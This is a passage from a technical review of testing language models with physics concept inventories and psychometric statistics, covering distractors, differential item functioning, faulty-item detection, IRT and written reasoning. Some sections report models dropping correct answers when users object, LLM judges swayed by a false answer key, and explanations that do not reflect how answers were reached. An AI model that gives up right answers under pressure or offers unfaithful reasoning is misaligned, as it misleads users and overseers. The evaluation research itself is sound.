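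They tried the measure on a 47-question test of force and motion with two groups of students in Botswana, one of 48 and one of 206. On seven questions, few students answered correctly and the wrong answers were highly concentrated. About 80 percent of those wrong answers matched a misconception known from earlier interviews. A wide spread was harder to interpret, because several options could express the same misconception. On one such question, the scaled value was 0.71 in the first group, yet 75 percent of the wrong answers expressed the same misconception.

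An older measure by Lei Bao and Edward Redish uses the sum of squared shares, which gives more weight to the largest group, so the two measures can disagree. If 13 wrong answers split 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective number is 2.2. If ten split 5 and 5, it is 2.0. The new measure ranks the second case as more concentrated, although 77 percent of the wrong answers in the first case were the same distractor. The older measure is better for finding a single dominant misconception.

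Leaving out the right answers removes one weakness of the entropy over all answers, but the new measure still needs care with models. A single wrong answer always gives an effective number of 1, so the measure depends on sample size, although it has been described as independent of it. This matters for strong models because they make few errors. Repeated runs of one model can also give 1 without any misconception. GPT-5.2's misreading of the drone picture, for example, would do so. Comparing different models is more informative, and *ADAGE* reports that models which miss a question tend to choose the same distractor. They may share a misconception or have learned from much the same text.

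### Errors that no option covers

Both measures cover only the options a question offers. Savage and Rebello (2025), in *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, removed the options from three questions about energy and momentum and had more than 1,100 students write explanations instead. GPT-4o graded these and sorted the wrong ones into categories. One question was about a bullet that lodges in a wooden block and a bullet that bounces off a steel block. In the largest category, with 34 percent of all answers, students misused the difference between elastic and inelastic collisions. None of the question's original distractors expressed that idea, though one overlapped with another large category, misapplied momentum.

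This agrees with Rebello and Zollman's earlier finding that some students' own answers to FCI questions fit none of the options. But the mismatch may be smaller than it looks. A human grader checked GPT-4o's marking on 231 students' answers but not its categories, and categories such as "misapplying the momentum principle" are much broader than a distractor. On the other two questions, the options only listed which principles apply, so an explanation that misused a principle could hardly match any of them.

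If options written for students miss some of the students' own ideas, they will miss more of a model's. But if a model repeatedly chooses the same student error across new settings and option orders, and stops choosing it where the misconception would not lead to it, that is good evidence that the model follows a similar rule. A model that rarely chooses student errors may still have wrong ideas of its own, as the argument about non-human misunderstandings implies.

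A misconception can even produce the right answer. Suppose a model applies the false rule that colliding bodies exert equal forces only in elastic collisions, which lose no kinetic energy. The trolley item doesn't mention energy, so the model might treat the collision as elastic and choose C, the right answer.

### Distractors from the models' own failures

The remedy is to build options for models the way test makers build them for students, starting with open questions. Test makers would ask several models the trolley question many times, in several settings and without options. They would use control questions to identify and set aside failures caused by a misread picture or an unclear word, then sort the rest by the underlying idea. If 11 of 200 answers said that the forces are equal only in an elastic collision, that idea would become an option. A second item in which the trolleys stick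 together would be even better, because the idea would lead to a wrong answer there. Finally, they would check that models which gave the idea in their own words also choose the new option.

Having a model invent distractors is quicker than collecting students' wrong answers, but not equivalent. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors written by different models resemble one another and are generally unlike those written by people. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), models had only moderate success in predicting students' most common wrong answer, and did much worse with the least common one. Invented distractors can still mislead models. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, models wrote most of the strongest distractors, and the tested models assigned these a higher probability than the right answer about two-thirds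 of the time. But a person had selected them in advance as the most tempting, so their strength isn't due only to who wrote them. A tempting option also doesn't show what mistake a model would make if it weren't given options.

A distractor taken from one model's wrong answers will lower that model's score more than other models' scores. The test should therefore compare only models that were not used to build it, or take the same number of distractors from each model it compares.

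These distractors would also go out of date quickly. Students arrive each year with much the same ideas about force, which is why a test from 1992 still works. A model's errors can disappear with the next version, or even with a change of settings, as GPT-5.2's mistake about the falling pendulum did when the researchers turned reasoning on. Once a test is public, its options and the discussion of them can also enter the training text. A new model that avoids the option about elastic collisions may have learned the third law, or only that this option is wrong. It may also make new errors that no option covers. Researchers therefore have to put the open questions to each generation again. If they kept the student distractors unchanged beside the new ones, they could still compare generations on the errors that people make.

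## Item statistics and psychometric models applied to language models

Giving a concept test to many models produces the same kind of table as giving it to a class, with a row for each test taker, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in every cell. A statistics program can calculate difficulties, discriminations and IRT curves from either table, but the results are meaningful only under assumptions that hold fairly well for students and often fail for models.

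| Assumption | What needs it | Why it is doubtful for models |
|---|---|---|
| The test takers are a sample from some population. | Item difficulty, discrimination, KR-20 | Researchers use whatever models are available, and nobody has agreed on the population. |
| Test takers answer independently of one another. | Significance tests, margins of error in IRT | Runs of one model share all their parameters, and related models share much of their training. |
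| One main ability explains the answers. | Standard IRT, total scores | Reading a drawing, recalling a fact and applying a law may improve separately. |
| Items work alike for everyone of equal ability. | Placing two groups on one scale | Contamination or a picture can change an item for models but not for students. |

IRT also assumes that, at a given ability, the answer to one item doesn't affect the answer to the next. Models can meet this condition better than people, because researchers can give a model each item in a new conversation.

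### Twenty runs are not twenty students

One student's slip on the trolley item is weak evidence about whether the next student will slip, because the two have separate memories. Twenty runs of one model, however, use the same parameters and differ mainly in the random choice of tokens, so if the model has learned a wrong rule, it may make the same error in all 20 runs.

Statisticians allow for such repetition by calculating an effective sample size. Suppose n answers to an item come in sets of m, and two answers from the same set correlate at ρ. Together they contain about as much information as

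n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent answers. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, ran six chatbots 20 times each. If runs of the same chatbot correlate at 0.8, the 120 answers to an item are worth

120 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) = 7.4 independent answers

A correlation this high is realistic. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 FCI questions 100 times, and on 14 of them it was either always right or always wrong.

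The effective size matters for claims about models in general. For claims about the six chatbots themselves, every run makes the estimate of each chatbot's accuracy more precise. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, likewise note that repeated queries may reduce the noise in one model's results but don't create new respondents.

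Assigning roles to a language model does not solve the problem. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model repeatedly answered a rating-scale questionnaire as each of 200 invented people. Each invented person's answers varied only about a third as much as a statistical model fitted to data from real people predicted.

Different models may also be closely related. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed answers from 1,000 openly available models to MMLU, a widely used test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Only 869 of the models were distinct, and these came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Those 50 combinations are not independent either, because models of different sizes in the same family are usually trained on much the same text.

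It is also unclear which population such a sample represents. It could be the models people use most, every model on a public leaderboard, or the models that companies will release next year, and an item's difficulty can differ between these populations. Paquin and Jain found that difficulty estimates were stable within their collection of 1,000 models, with a correlation of 0.99 between two random halves. But the estimates changed as models changed, and the correlation between 99 early models and 606 more recent ones was 0.83. FCI results, by contrast, stayed stable for decades in courses where the teaching had not changed.

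### Are the same items hard for students and models?

If language models answered as students do, test makers could estimate item difficulty without recruiting students. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested whether they do, using 18 openly available models. The questions were 549 on reading, history and economics from the American national assessment and 504 on reading from Cambridge English tests. For each question, the researchers compared the share of people who answered correctly with the probability that a model gave to the correct letter, averaged over four orders of the options.

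Models matched people most closely on the easiest Cambridge questions, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. Even a correlation of 0.56 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in difficulty unexplained (1 − 0.56² = 0.69). On some history questions for fourth-graders, models were more confident on the items that children found harder. Säuberli and colleagues had adjusted the spread of each model's probabilities to fit the human answers, so these results are close to a best case. They conclude that models should not replace people in trials of new tests, at least without further training or examples.

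Detailed instructions can make simulated item difficulties match real ones much more closely. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, had models simulate 536 students taking a 15-item test on subtracting fractions. When asked to predict a typical student's answers, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash produced item difficulties that had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with those of 536 real students. The researchers then told the model which of five skills each simulated student had mastered. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the skills were assigned at random and to 0.90 when they were distributed as in the real class.

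These are the best results among eight model configurations. Much of the improvement probably comes from the list of skills, since an item that requires three of them will be harder for such students than an item that requires one. The real distribution of skills also came from students' answers to the same test, and the makers of a new test would not yet have those answers.

A poor match between models and students doesn't show that models lack the concepts. An item may be hard for students because of a misconception that models don't share, or hard for models because of a picture that students read easily. In either case, students' item statistics can't be applied to models.

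### Comparing test takers of equal ability

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when test takers from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite equal measured ability. Ability is usually measured by the score on all the other items. Test makers normally look for DIF between groups of people. For example, a mathematics question in complicated English may be harder for students still learning the language than for others equally good at mathematics.

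In an invented example, 100 students and 100 unrelated models answer the trolley item. The researchers divide them into two groups by their scores on the rest of the test.

| Score on the other items | Students right | Students wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 48 | 5 | 15 |
| High | 16 | 4 | 52 | 28 |

Overall, 57 percent of the models and 48 percent of the students are right. But among low scorers, 40 percent of students and 25 percent of models are right, and among high scorers, 80 and 65 percent. The models do better overall only because more of them are high scorers. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines the comparisons within the groups. With n for the number of test takers in a group, it is

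α = [sum of (students right × models wrong / n)] / [sum of (students wrong × models right / n)]

which gives

α = (32 × 15/100 + 16 × 28/100) / (48 × 5/100 + 4 × 52/100) = 9.28 / 4.48 = 2.07

At equal ability, a student's odds of answering correctly are about twice a model's. By a common convention, a difference in odds is negligible if it is less than a factor of 1.5 and large if it is at least a factor of 2.

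Zeinfeld and colleagues applied this method to two tests. One was a chemistry test with 22 multiple-choice items and 931 high-school students, and the other was the quantitative part of a university entrance exam, with 40 items and over 4,800 people. The chatbots were an older and a newer model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Each run received the whole test as a PDF file and returned a list of answers. The researchers also used logistic regression, in which

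log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the score on the other items, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. A nonzero β₂ means one group has an advantage at equal ability, and β₃ allows that advantage to change with ability. An item was flagged if either coefficient was statistically significant and the group terms improved the model's fit by at least a set amount.

The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 17 items on the chemistry test and 29 on the entrance exam. Logistic regression flagged ten on each test, all of which Mantel–Haenszel also flagged. For all 20 shared items, however, the published tables show a chatbot advantage under one method and a disadvantage under the other.

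The two methods disagree 20 times out of 20, which is too consistent to be noise, so one set of labels is probably reversed. The raw chemistry scores suggest that the logistic regression labels are correct, since their direction agrees with the raw scores on all ten flagged items. On question 6, for example, logistic regression reports a chatbot disadvantage, and 92 percent of the students but only 48 percent of the chatbots were right, although the chatbots did slightly better on the test as a whole. Zeinfeld and colleagues instead cite questions 6 and 7 as cases in which chatbots had an advantage that the raw scores hid. The trolley example shows that such reversals are possible, but these two questions are not good evidence of one.

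### What the placebo test could detect

Zeinfeld and colleagues measured how often the methods raise false alarms by replacing the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and rerunning the analysis, 50 times for each test. Any item flagged in this *placebo test* was a false alarm, because both groups were random samples of the same people.

On the entrance exam, logistic regression produced no false positives. The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged most items at least once, and the researchers judged it too noisy to use alone. However, its 67 false positives came from 40 × 50 = 2,000 tests, a rate of about 3 percent, which is within what a 5 percent significance threshold permits.

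On the chemistry test, logistic regression wrongly flagged three items in 8 to 11 of the 50 repetitions. Scores on these items hardly correlated with scores on the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using logistic regression only for items with a correlation of at least 0.20.

The placebo test can't reveal false alarms caused by repeated runs, because its groups consisted of 60 different people. Suppose 70 percent of students get an item right, and so do 70 percent of models in general. A researcher picks six models, and each gives the same answer in all 20 runs. Treating the 120 answers as independent gives a standard error of

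√(0.7 × 0.3 / 120) = 0.042

so any score more than 8 points away from 70 percent looks significant. But six models that never vary can only score 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100 percent, and only 67 percent is close enough. The chance that exactly four of the six are right is

15 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3² = 0.32

The researcher would therefore report a difference 68 percent of the time, although models in general are no different from students on this item. All those differences would count as large, so requiring a minimum effect size would not screen them out. A better placebo test would pick six students and enter each one's answers 20 times.

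DIF can also flag the wrong items, because it compares each item with the rest of the test. If the training text contained the answers to 20 of 22 questions, the chatbots would have high totals, and the analysis would compare them with excellent students. The two unseen questions would look like unusual weaknesses. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which leaked questions look like unusual strengths.

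### How experts explained the flagged items

Two chemistry experts read the chemistry items that logistic regression had flagged. Chatbots did better than students of equal ability on four of these items. One requires knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms, a point students often get wrong. Another requires applying the conservation of mass to a whole experiment. The other two involve tracking a concentration through several steps and working out oxidation states.

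The experts discussed four items on which chatbots did worse. Two depend on diagrams of particles in solution. The other two depend on the exact wording and on calculations with several steps.

The difficulty with diagrams agrees with the physics studies, in which misread pictures caused many errors. The explanation about calculations is less convincing, because one of the items chatbots did better on also has several steps. All of the explanations are hypotheses, because the experts knew the direction of each difference before they read the items and did not examine any unflagged items for comparison. A fair test would have the experts predict the direction for new items before seeing any results.

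Zeinfeld and colleagues also say that the chatbots' success on questions built around misconceptions conflicts with Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk's finding that models make some of the same errors as students. Both can be true, since a model may answer most such questions correctly and still tend to choose the students' most common wrong answer when it misses one.

### Finding bad items

Finding faulty items is the best supported of the three main uses of these statistics with models, because people can read the suspicious items and check them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If that score captures all the information the test gives about a model's ability, better models should do better on every item, and no two items should correlate negatively. An item that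 correlates weakly or negatively with the others is therefore suspicious.

They applied this method to nine benchmarks with answers from 40 to 91 models, and experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84 percent of those questions were faulty. In one, a sum about buying ice lollies and ice creams, the marking program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", so models that used the question's own notation lost the point. Such faults can greatly change a model's ranking. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place after others corrected the test.

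The method worked better with more models and when they came from more organisations. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and renewing them every three months. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) introduces a statistic that still worked well on samples of 50 respondents and 200 items. On three full benchmarks, it ranked a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one 86 to 91 percent of the time. Ordinary correlations did so 87 to 89 percent of the time, so the choice of statistic seems to matter little.

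This screening could remove good items from a concept test. Suppose strong models have learned to answer "equal" to every question about two colliding trolleys, while weak models guess. On the contrast item about acceleration, the strong models are wrong and the weak ones are sometimes right. The item correlates negatively with the rest of the test and looks faulty, although it is the only one that exposes the template. Truong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a safety benchmark question that used "bird" as slang for a woman, where models that took the word literally scored higher. That question was ambiguous, but statistics alone are not enough to distinguish an ambiguous question from a good contrast item. Hardy and colleagues also stress that a low value does not identify the cause, so people should read every suspicious item before removing it.

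### Ranking models

IRT is most useful for ranking models that have answered different items, because it can still place their abilities on one scale. When all the models have answered the same items, it may add nothing. In the simplest version of IRT, all items have the same discrimination and the estimated ability depends only on the number of right answers, so the ranking is the same as by raw score.

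More complex item response theory (IRT) models give more weight to items with high discrimination, which is risky if discrimination is unstable. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted IRT models to answers from about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, using translated versions of GSM8K in 11 languages and of MMLU in seven. They then measured how consistently the items ranked across languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the mathematics problems, agreement was 0.54 for difficulty but only about 0.18 for discrimination.

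They also checked whether half the items could replace the whole test. On the mathematics problems, a half chosen by IRT difficulty ranked new models almost exactly as the full set did (correlation 0.97), but a random half did nearly as well (about 0.96). When they chose items in one language and ranked models in another, choosing by the share of right answers worked as well as IRT. Shorter tests can therefore preserve a ranking, but these results give little reason to prefer IRT for choosing the items.

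Dhar and colleagues found that translation significantly changed the difficulty of 48 percent of the mathematics problems and 32 percent of the MMLU questions, even after allowing for some languages being harder overall. For these items, the chance of a right answer shifted by about 38 percentage points on average. The exact percentages are uncertain because the calculation treats related models as independent, but shifts of this size are too large to ignore. In Swahili, 69 percent of the MMLU questions changed in difficulty, so a ranking of models on the English questions may not hold in that language.

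A model's estimated ability also depends on how the test is run, including the prompt and marking rules. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, they found systematic differences in estimated ability between the two testing procedures.

IRT also shows why an easy inventory is poor at ranking strong models. The standard error of an ability estimate is approximately

1 / √[sum of a²P(1 − P) over all items]

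where a is an item's discrimination and P the chance of a right answer. On a test with 30 items and a = 1.5, a test taker with P = 0.5 on every item has a standard error of 0.24. For one with P = 0.95, it is 0.56, more than twice as large. If a model gets every item right, the usual estimate of its ability is infinite. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 percent on the unpublished relativity inventory, so a test of that difficulty could hardly distinguish it from a stronger model.

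Even on very long tests, small differences in rank mean little. Paquin and Jain found seven pairs of duplicate models whose total MMLU scores agreed to within 0.1 percent. One pair was still 11 places apart in the overall ranking, and one pair was 23 places apart on the science and mathematics questions.

### What a score measures

A test can rank models consistently without measuring the intended ability. Researchers often look for the abilities behind a set of scores with factor analysis, the method that Huffman and Heller applied to students' FCI answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor in such studies tends to be a stand-in for model size. If two scores each correlate at 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common, they still correlate with each other at

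0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

In the same way, shoe size and vocabulary go together among children of different ages, but no single ability lies behind both.

Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, assumes that a language model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, and it allows for measurement error. On public leaderboard results, it removed the dominant size factor and fitted better than ordinary factor analysis after adjusting for complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than a method based only on size and past scores. It can only be used for language models of known size, which excludes most leading commercial ones. If larger models understand more physics, removing the effect of size could also hide some of that understanding.

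Paquin and Jain asked whether MMLU measures one ability or two. They fitted an IRT model with separate abilities for science and mathematics questions and for all the others, and the two abilities correlated at 0.965. The two-ability model predicted withheld answers significantly better, and Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mixes abilities that are "fundamentally separable". The improvement was tiny, however. Summed over 703,696 answers, the log probability rose by 243.6, or

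243.6 / 703,696 = 0.00035 per answer

so the probability given to each actual answer rose by about 0.035 percent on average.

Paquin and Jain also report that 22 percent of the 50 models with the highest total scores drop out of the top 50 when models are ranked on science and mathematics alone. They accept that this is not independent evidence for two abilities, because any shorter test reorders models. Random selections of 19 whole subjects, the number in the science and mathematics group, displaced 22.4 percent of the top 50 on average.

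A correlation of 0.965 doesn't prove there is only one ability. The models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and almost any two skills improve together across such a range. The correlation could be weaker among the strongest models. Individual items also worked differently in different model families. Compared with Llama models of similar total score, models from the Mixtral, Solar and Yi families showed at least moderate differential item functioning (DIF) on 30 to 45 percent of the questions. Models with the same total score can therefore have quite different strengths, although including many closely related models within a family may exaggerate the differences.

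Conceptual understanding and template matching are hard to separate with factor analysis, because both probably improve with model size and training. If they lead to the same answers on every item, factor analysis can't tell them apart. The data have to include items on which they lead to different answers, such as contrast items, and enough unrelated models whose answers to those items differ.

Benchmark makers seldom address such questions in detail. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted as evidence a mere suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. 32 percent compared models with people, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The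 percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

Better statistics would not have fixed all of these benchmarks, because statistics describe only the items in a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME mathematics competition, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME results don't predict how it would handle larger numbers, and no analysis of its answers could reveal this.

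## Definitions, explanations and learned rules as evidence

A teacher who suspects that a student answered "equal" from a template can ask why. Think-aloud interviews bring out such reasons, but they take too long for a whole class, so test makers also use *two-tier items*, which ask for an answer and then for the reason behind it, usually with options for both. A second tier for the trolley item might be:

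> What is the main reason for your answer?
>
> 1. Two bodies that interact always exert equal and opposite forces on each other.
> 2. The forces have to cancel, because nothing else is pushing the trolleys.
> 3. Trolleys like these lose no energy when they collide.
> 4. The heavier or faster body pushes harder.

A student who chooses C and then reason 3 has reached the right answer by a false rule, which the first tier alone would not reveal. The second tier also makes a correct guess less likely. With five answers and four reasons, the chance of guessing both correctly is 5 percent (1/5 × 1/4), compared with 20 percent for the answer alone.

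The second tier, which asks for the reason behind an answer, reveals less about a model than about a student. Textbooks often print "equal" and "Newton's third law" together, so one template can supply both the answer and the reason. Open-ended explanations are harder to match to a template, but they may not describe how the model got its answer.

### What a written reason can show

A language model produces its tokens in order, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have helped produce it. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but the network also does calculations that never appear in the text.

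In *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 screenshots of the FCI questions and asked for an answer and a short explanation, 40 times per question. By their counts, 686 of the 1,200 answers were right, and only one of those had wrong reasoning. In that question, a woman pushes a box at constant speed and then doubles her force F. GPT-4 correctly answered that the box keeps speeding up, but explained that its acceleration doubles. This is wrong because friction had been balancing F, so the net force rises from zero to F and the acceleration from zero to F/m.

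GPT-4 gave a right answer with wrong reasoning in only one case in 686. Wrong answers with correct reasoning were far more common, mostly on questions with pictures. In one response, GPT-4 chose the option that adds two perpendicular speeds as plain numbers, then explained that the Pythagorean theorem applies. For speeds of 3 and 4 metres per second, the chosen option gives 7 metres per second and the explanation gives 5. But in most of the published examples, GPT-4 gave the letter of its answer before the explanation. A model that has only recalled a letter can write a correct explanation for it, so the rarity of right answers with wrong reasoning is weak evidence about how GPT-4 reached its answers.

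Even when a model reasons before answering, its answer may also not follow from that reasoning. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice falsified definitions of technical terms. In some cases, a model identified the error while reasoning but still accepted the definition. In addition, 78 falsified definitions were accepted by both reasoning models but rejected by at least one other model. To conclude that reasoning hurts, we would need to compare that count with the number of definitions for which the opposite happened. Some of the falsifications are also debatable. For example, one definition says that a standby element starts working when the primary element fails, and the falsified version only omits that the failure is in the primary element.

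A better way to check a stated reason is to test whether it helps predict the model's other answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people read a model's answer and explanation, then predict its answer to a follow-up question. For example, if a model denies that Chinese is commonly spoken in Brazil, a reader might predict that it will say Portuguese is. Readers could make that prediction from their own knowledge, so the test also has to measure how well they predict without the explanation.

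The follow-up to the trolley question should have an answer that depends on the model's reason for calling the forces equal. Suppose one trolley pushes another and both speed up. A model that cited the third law should answer that the trolleys' forces on each other are still equal, whereas a model that reasoned that the forces on a trolley must balance should answer that they are unequal.

Training can make a model's explanations better predictors of its answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model rewrites unfaithful reasoning so that a reader could use it to predict the answer to a changed question, though the reasoning does not mention that question. Such an explanation could describe the model's behaviour accurately even if the reasoning it gives did not cause the original answer. This matters less for a concept test, which examines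 how answers change from item to item.

### How often right answers contain wrong reasoning

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested newer models on much harder physics. They took the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions, that had no picture, required several steps and had an exact answer rather than multiple-choice options. After they removed faulty questions, 79 remained. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to each question in numbered steps, for a total of 237 solutions.

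The researchers recorded whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first to contain a false claim. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

| Solution | Number |
|---|---|
| Right answer, no error found | 130 |
| Right answer, with an error in the reasoning | 24 |
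| Wrong answer | 83 |

Of the 154 right answers, 24 (16 percent) came with an error. The answer did not depend on most of these errors. Eight were in lines of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to change the result. Only two right answers, about 1 percent, depended on a failed argument.

One of the two questions was how many values in a certain list lie below 14. The model's explanation incorrectly stated that the values come in identical pairs, but the two it counted are about 11.79 and 11.85, so the count was still right. The other question was which property of a violin changes when a mute is fitted, and whether it goes up or down. The model's answer was that the resonance frequency goes down, but its explanation for the decrease was about the amplitude.

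The 1 percent is uncertain. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79 percent of cases, and the lead author had to decide the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions that had a right answer but contained an error. GPT-5.5 was also one of the judges of its own solutions. The figure probably doesn't apply to concept inventories, because faulty reasoning can easily lead to the correct choice among five options but seldom leads to an exact answer by luck. False positives were far more common among students on the FCI, though researchers measured them with subquestions instead of written solutions.

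### Marking the argument without the answer

Experts take a long time to check written reasons, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models in this role. They scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, so flagging at random gives 0.5.

Without the correct answer, the judges averaged 0.64, and the best, Claude Fable 5, reached 0.84. With the correct answer, the average rose to 0.80. But a program that reads none of the reasoning and flags every solution with a wrong final answer would score

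½ × (83/107 + 130/130) = 0.89

because 83 of the 107 flawed solutions also had wrong answers. That program would miss all 24 flawed solutions with right answers, which are the ones that matter for detecting false positives. Knowing the correct answer didn't measurably help the judges with those either. The share they flagged fell by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes no change.

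The researchers then left the solutions unchanged but told seven of the judges that a wrong answer was correct. When this was the wrong answer the solution had reached, the judges flagged 66 percentage points fewer solutions than when given the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when given no answer. When the solution was sound, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83 percent of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the argument that was sound according to the reference labels.

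A judge grading explanations on a concept test should see neither the answer key nor the option the model chose. On an easy item, the judge can work out the correct answer without the key, so seeing the chosen option would reveal whether the model was right.

### Challenging an answer

An interviewer can also test a student's reasons by disputing the answer. A student who understands the third law should be able to defend the answer that the forces are equal, while one who has only memorised that answer may change it. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, tried this on 17 combinations of OpenAI models and reasoning settings, using two physics questions.

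They first asked each question 40 times. Then they inserted an invented answer into the conversation, as if the model had given it, followed by a user's objection arguing for a different option. They tried every pair of options in both orders, ten times each.

One question asks for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp 1 metre high. For a ball that starts from rest, the speed is

v = √[2gh / (1 + k)]

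where k is 0 if the ball slides without friction, 2/5 if it rolls as a solid sphere, and 2/3 if it rolls as a hollow one. The three options are therefore 4.4, 3.7 and 3.4 metres per second, and the last is the most realistic. At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 chose 3.4 in only one of 40 first attempts. When either the invented answer or the objection argued for 3.4, it nearly always chose that option. It could recognise the better argument but seldom produced it unaided. Objections of this kind can therefore give away the answer, which an interviewer's neutral "why?" does not.

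The other question is a modified version of the FCI picture question about a ball on a string. The table gives GPT-5's results on it. Each figure in the last two columns is based on 40 replies. The 8 percent in the first row was calculated from the study's other published figures.

| Reasoning setting | Right when first asked | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
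| Minimal | 38% | 8% | 15% |
| Low | 53% | 38% | 70% |
| Medium | 80% | 23% | 90% |
| High | 78% | 8% | 100% |

GPT-5 was equally unlikely to give up a right answer at the minimal and high settings. At the minimal setting, however, it usually kept the invented answer whether it was right or wrong, while at the high setting it kept right answers and dropped wrong ones when the objection was correct. Keeping a right answer is therefore evidence of understanding only if the model also gives up wrong ones.

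The fall from 38 to 23 percent between the low and medium settings doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 resisted objections better. A model that ignored the conversation and answered afresh would switch from the right answer to a wrong one as often as it gets the question wrong, which is 47 percent of the time at the low setting and 20 percent at the medium one. Of the low, medium and high settings, only the high one did clearly better than this, switching 8 percent of the time compared with the 22 percent expected from answering afresh. One picture question can't establish how GPT-5 responds to challenges about physics in general, and part of the difficulty was in reading the picture.

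### Defining a concept and applying it

Many explanations begin with a definition, and a correct definition can make the rest seem trustworthy. In their experiments on potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 percent of the definitions correct.

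Each model did three tasks with the concepts it had defined correctly. In *classification*, it had to decide whether something was an example of the concept. In *generation*, it had to produce an example under extra conditions, such as a certain theme or word. In *editing*, it had to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

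The first of these isn't the share of wrong answers. Classification questions have two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time, and the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. If a model guesses on a share g of the questions and knows the rest, then

share wrong = g / 2, so g = 2 × share wrong

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28 percent of the answers were wrong, as would be expected if the model had guessed on 55 percent of the questions and answered the rest correctly. Each of the other two rates is the share of responses that were wrong. The table gives the percentage wrong in each subject, as a simple average over the seven models.

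| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |
| Overall, as published | 28 | 40 | 40 |

The subjects differ so much that the overall rates depend on the mix of tasks. Game theory accounted for 630 of the 791 edited examples, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory. Models were also best at classifying and worst at generating in that subject. Some generation failures may come from the extra conditions instead of the concept. One condition for symmetric games was that no number may occur twice in the two players' payoffs. This is impossible, because each player's payoff for a choice in a symmetric game is the same as the other's would be with the roles reversed, so every payoff occurs at least twice. The condition affects at most seven of the 224 generated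 examples, so it can't explain the overall rate.

The pattern was reversed for the psychological biases. Models wrote examples that psychologists usually accepted, but often disagreed with the psychologists' majority verdict on whether internet forum posts showed a bias. Some of the disagreement may come from posts that are hard to classify.

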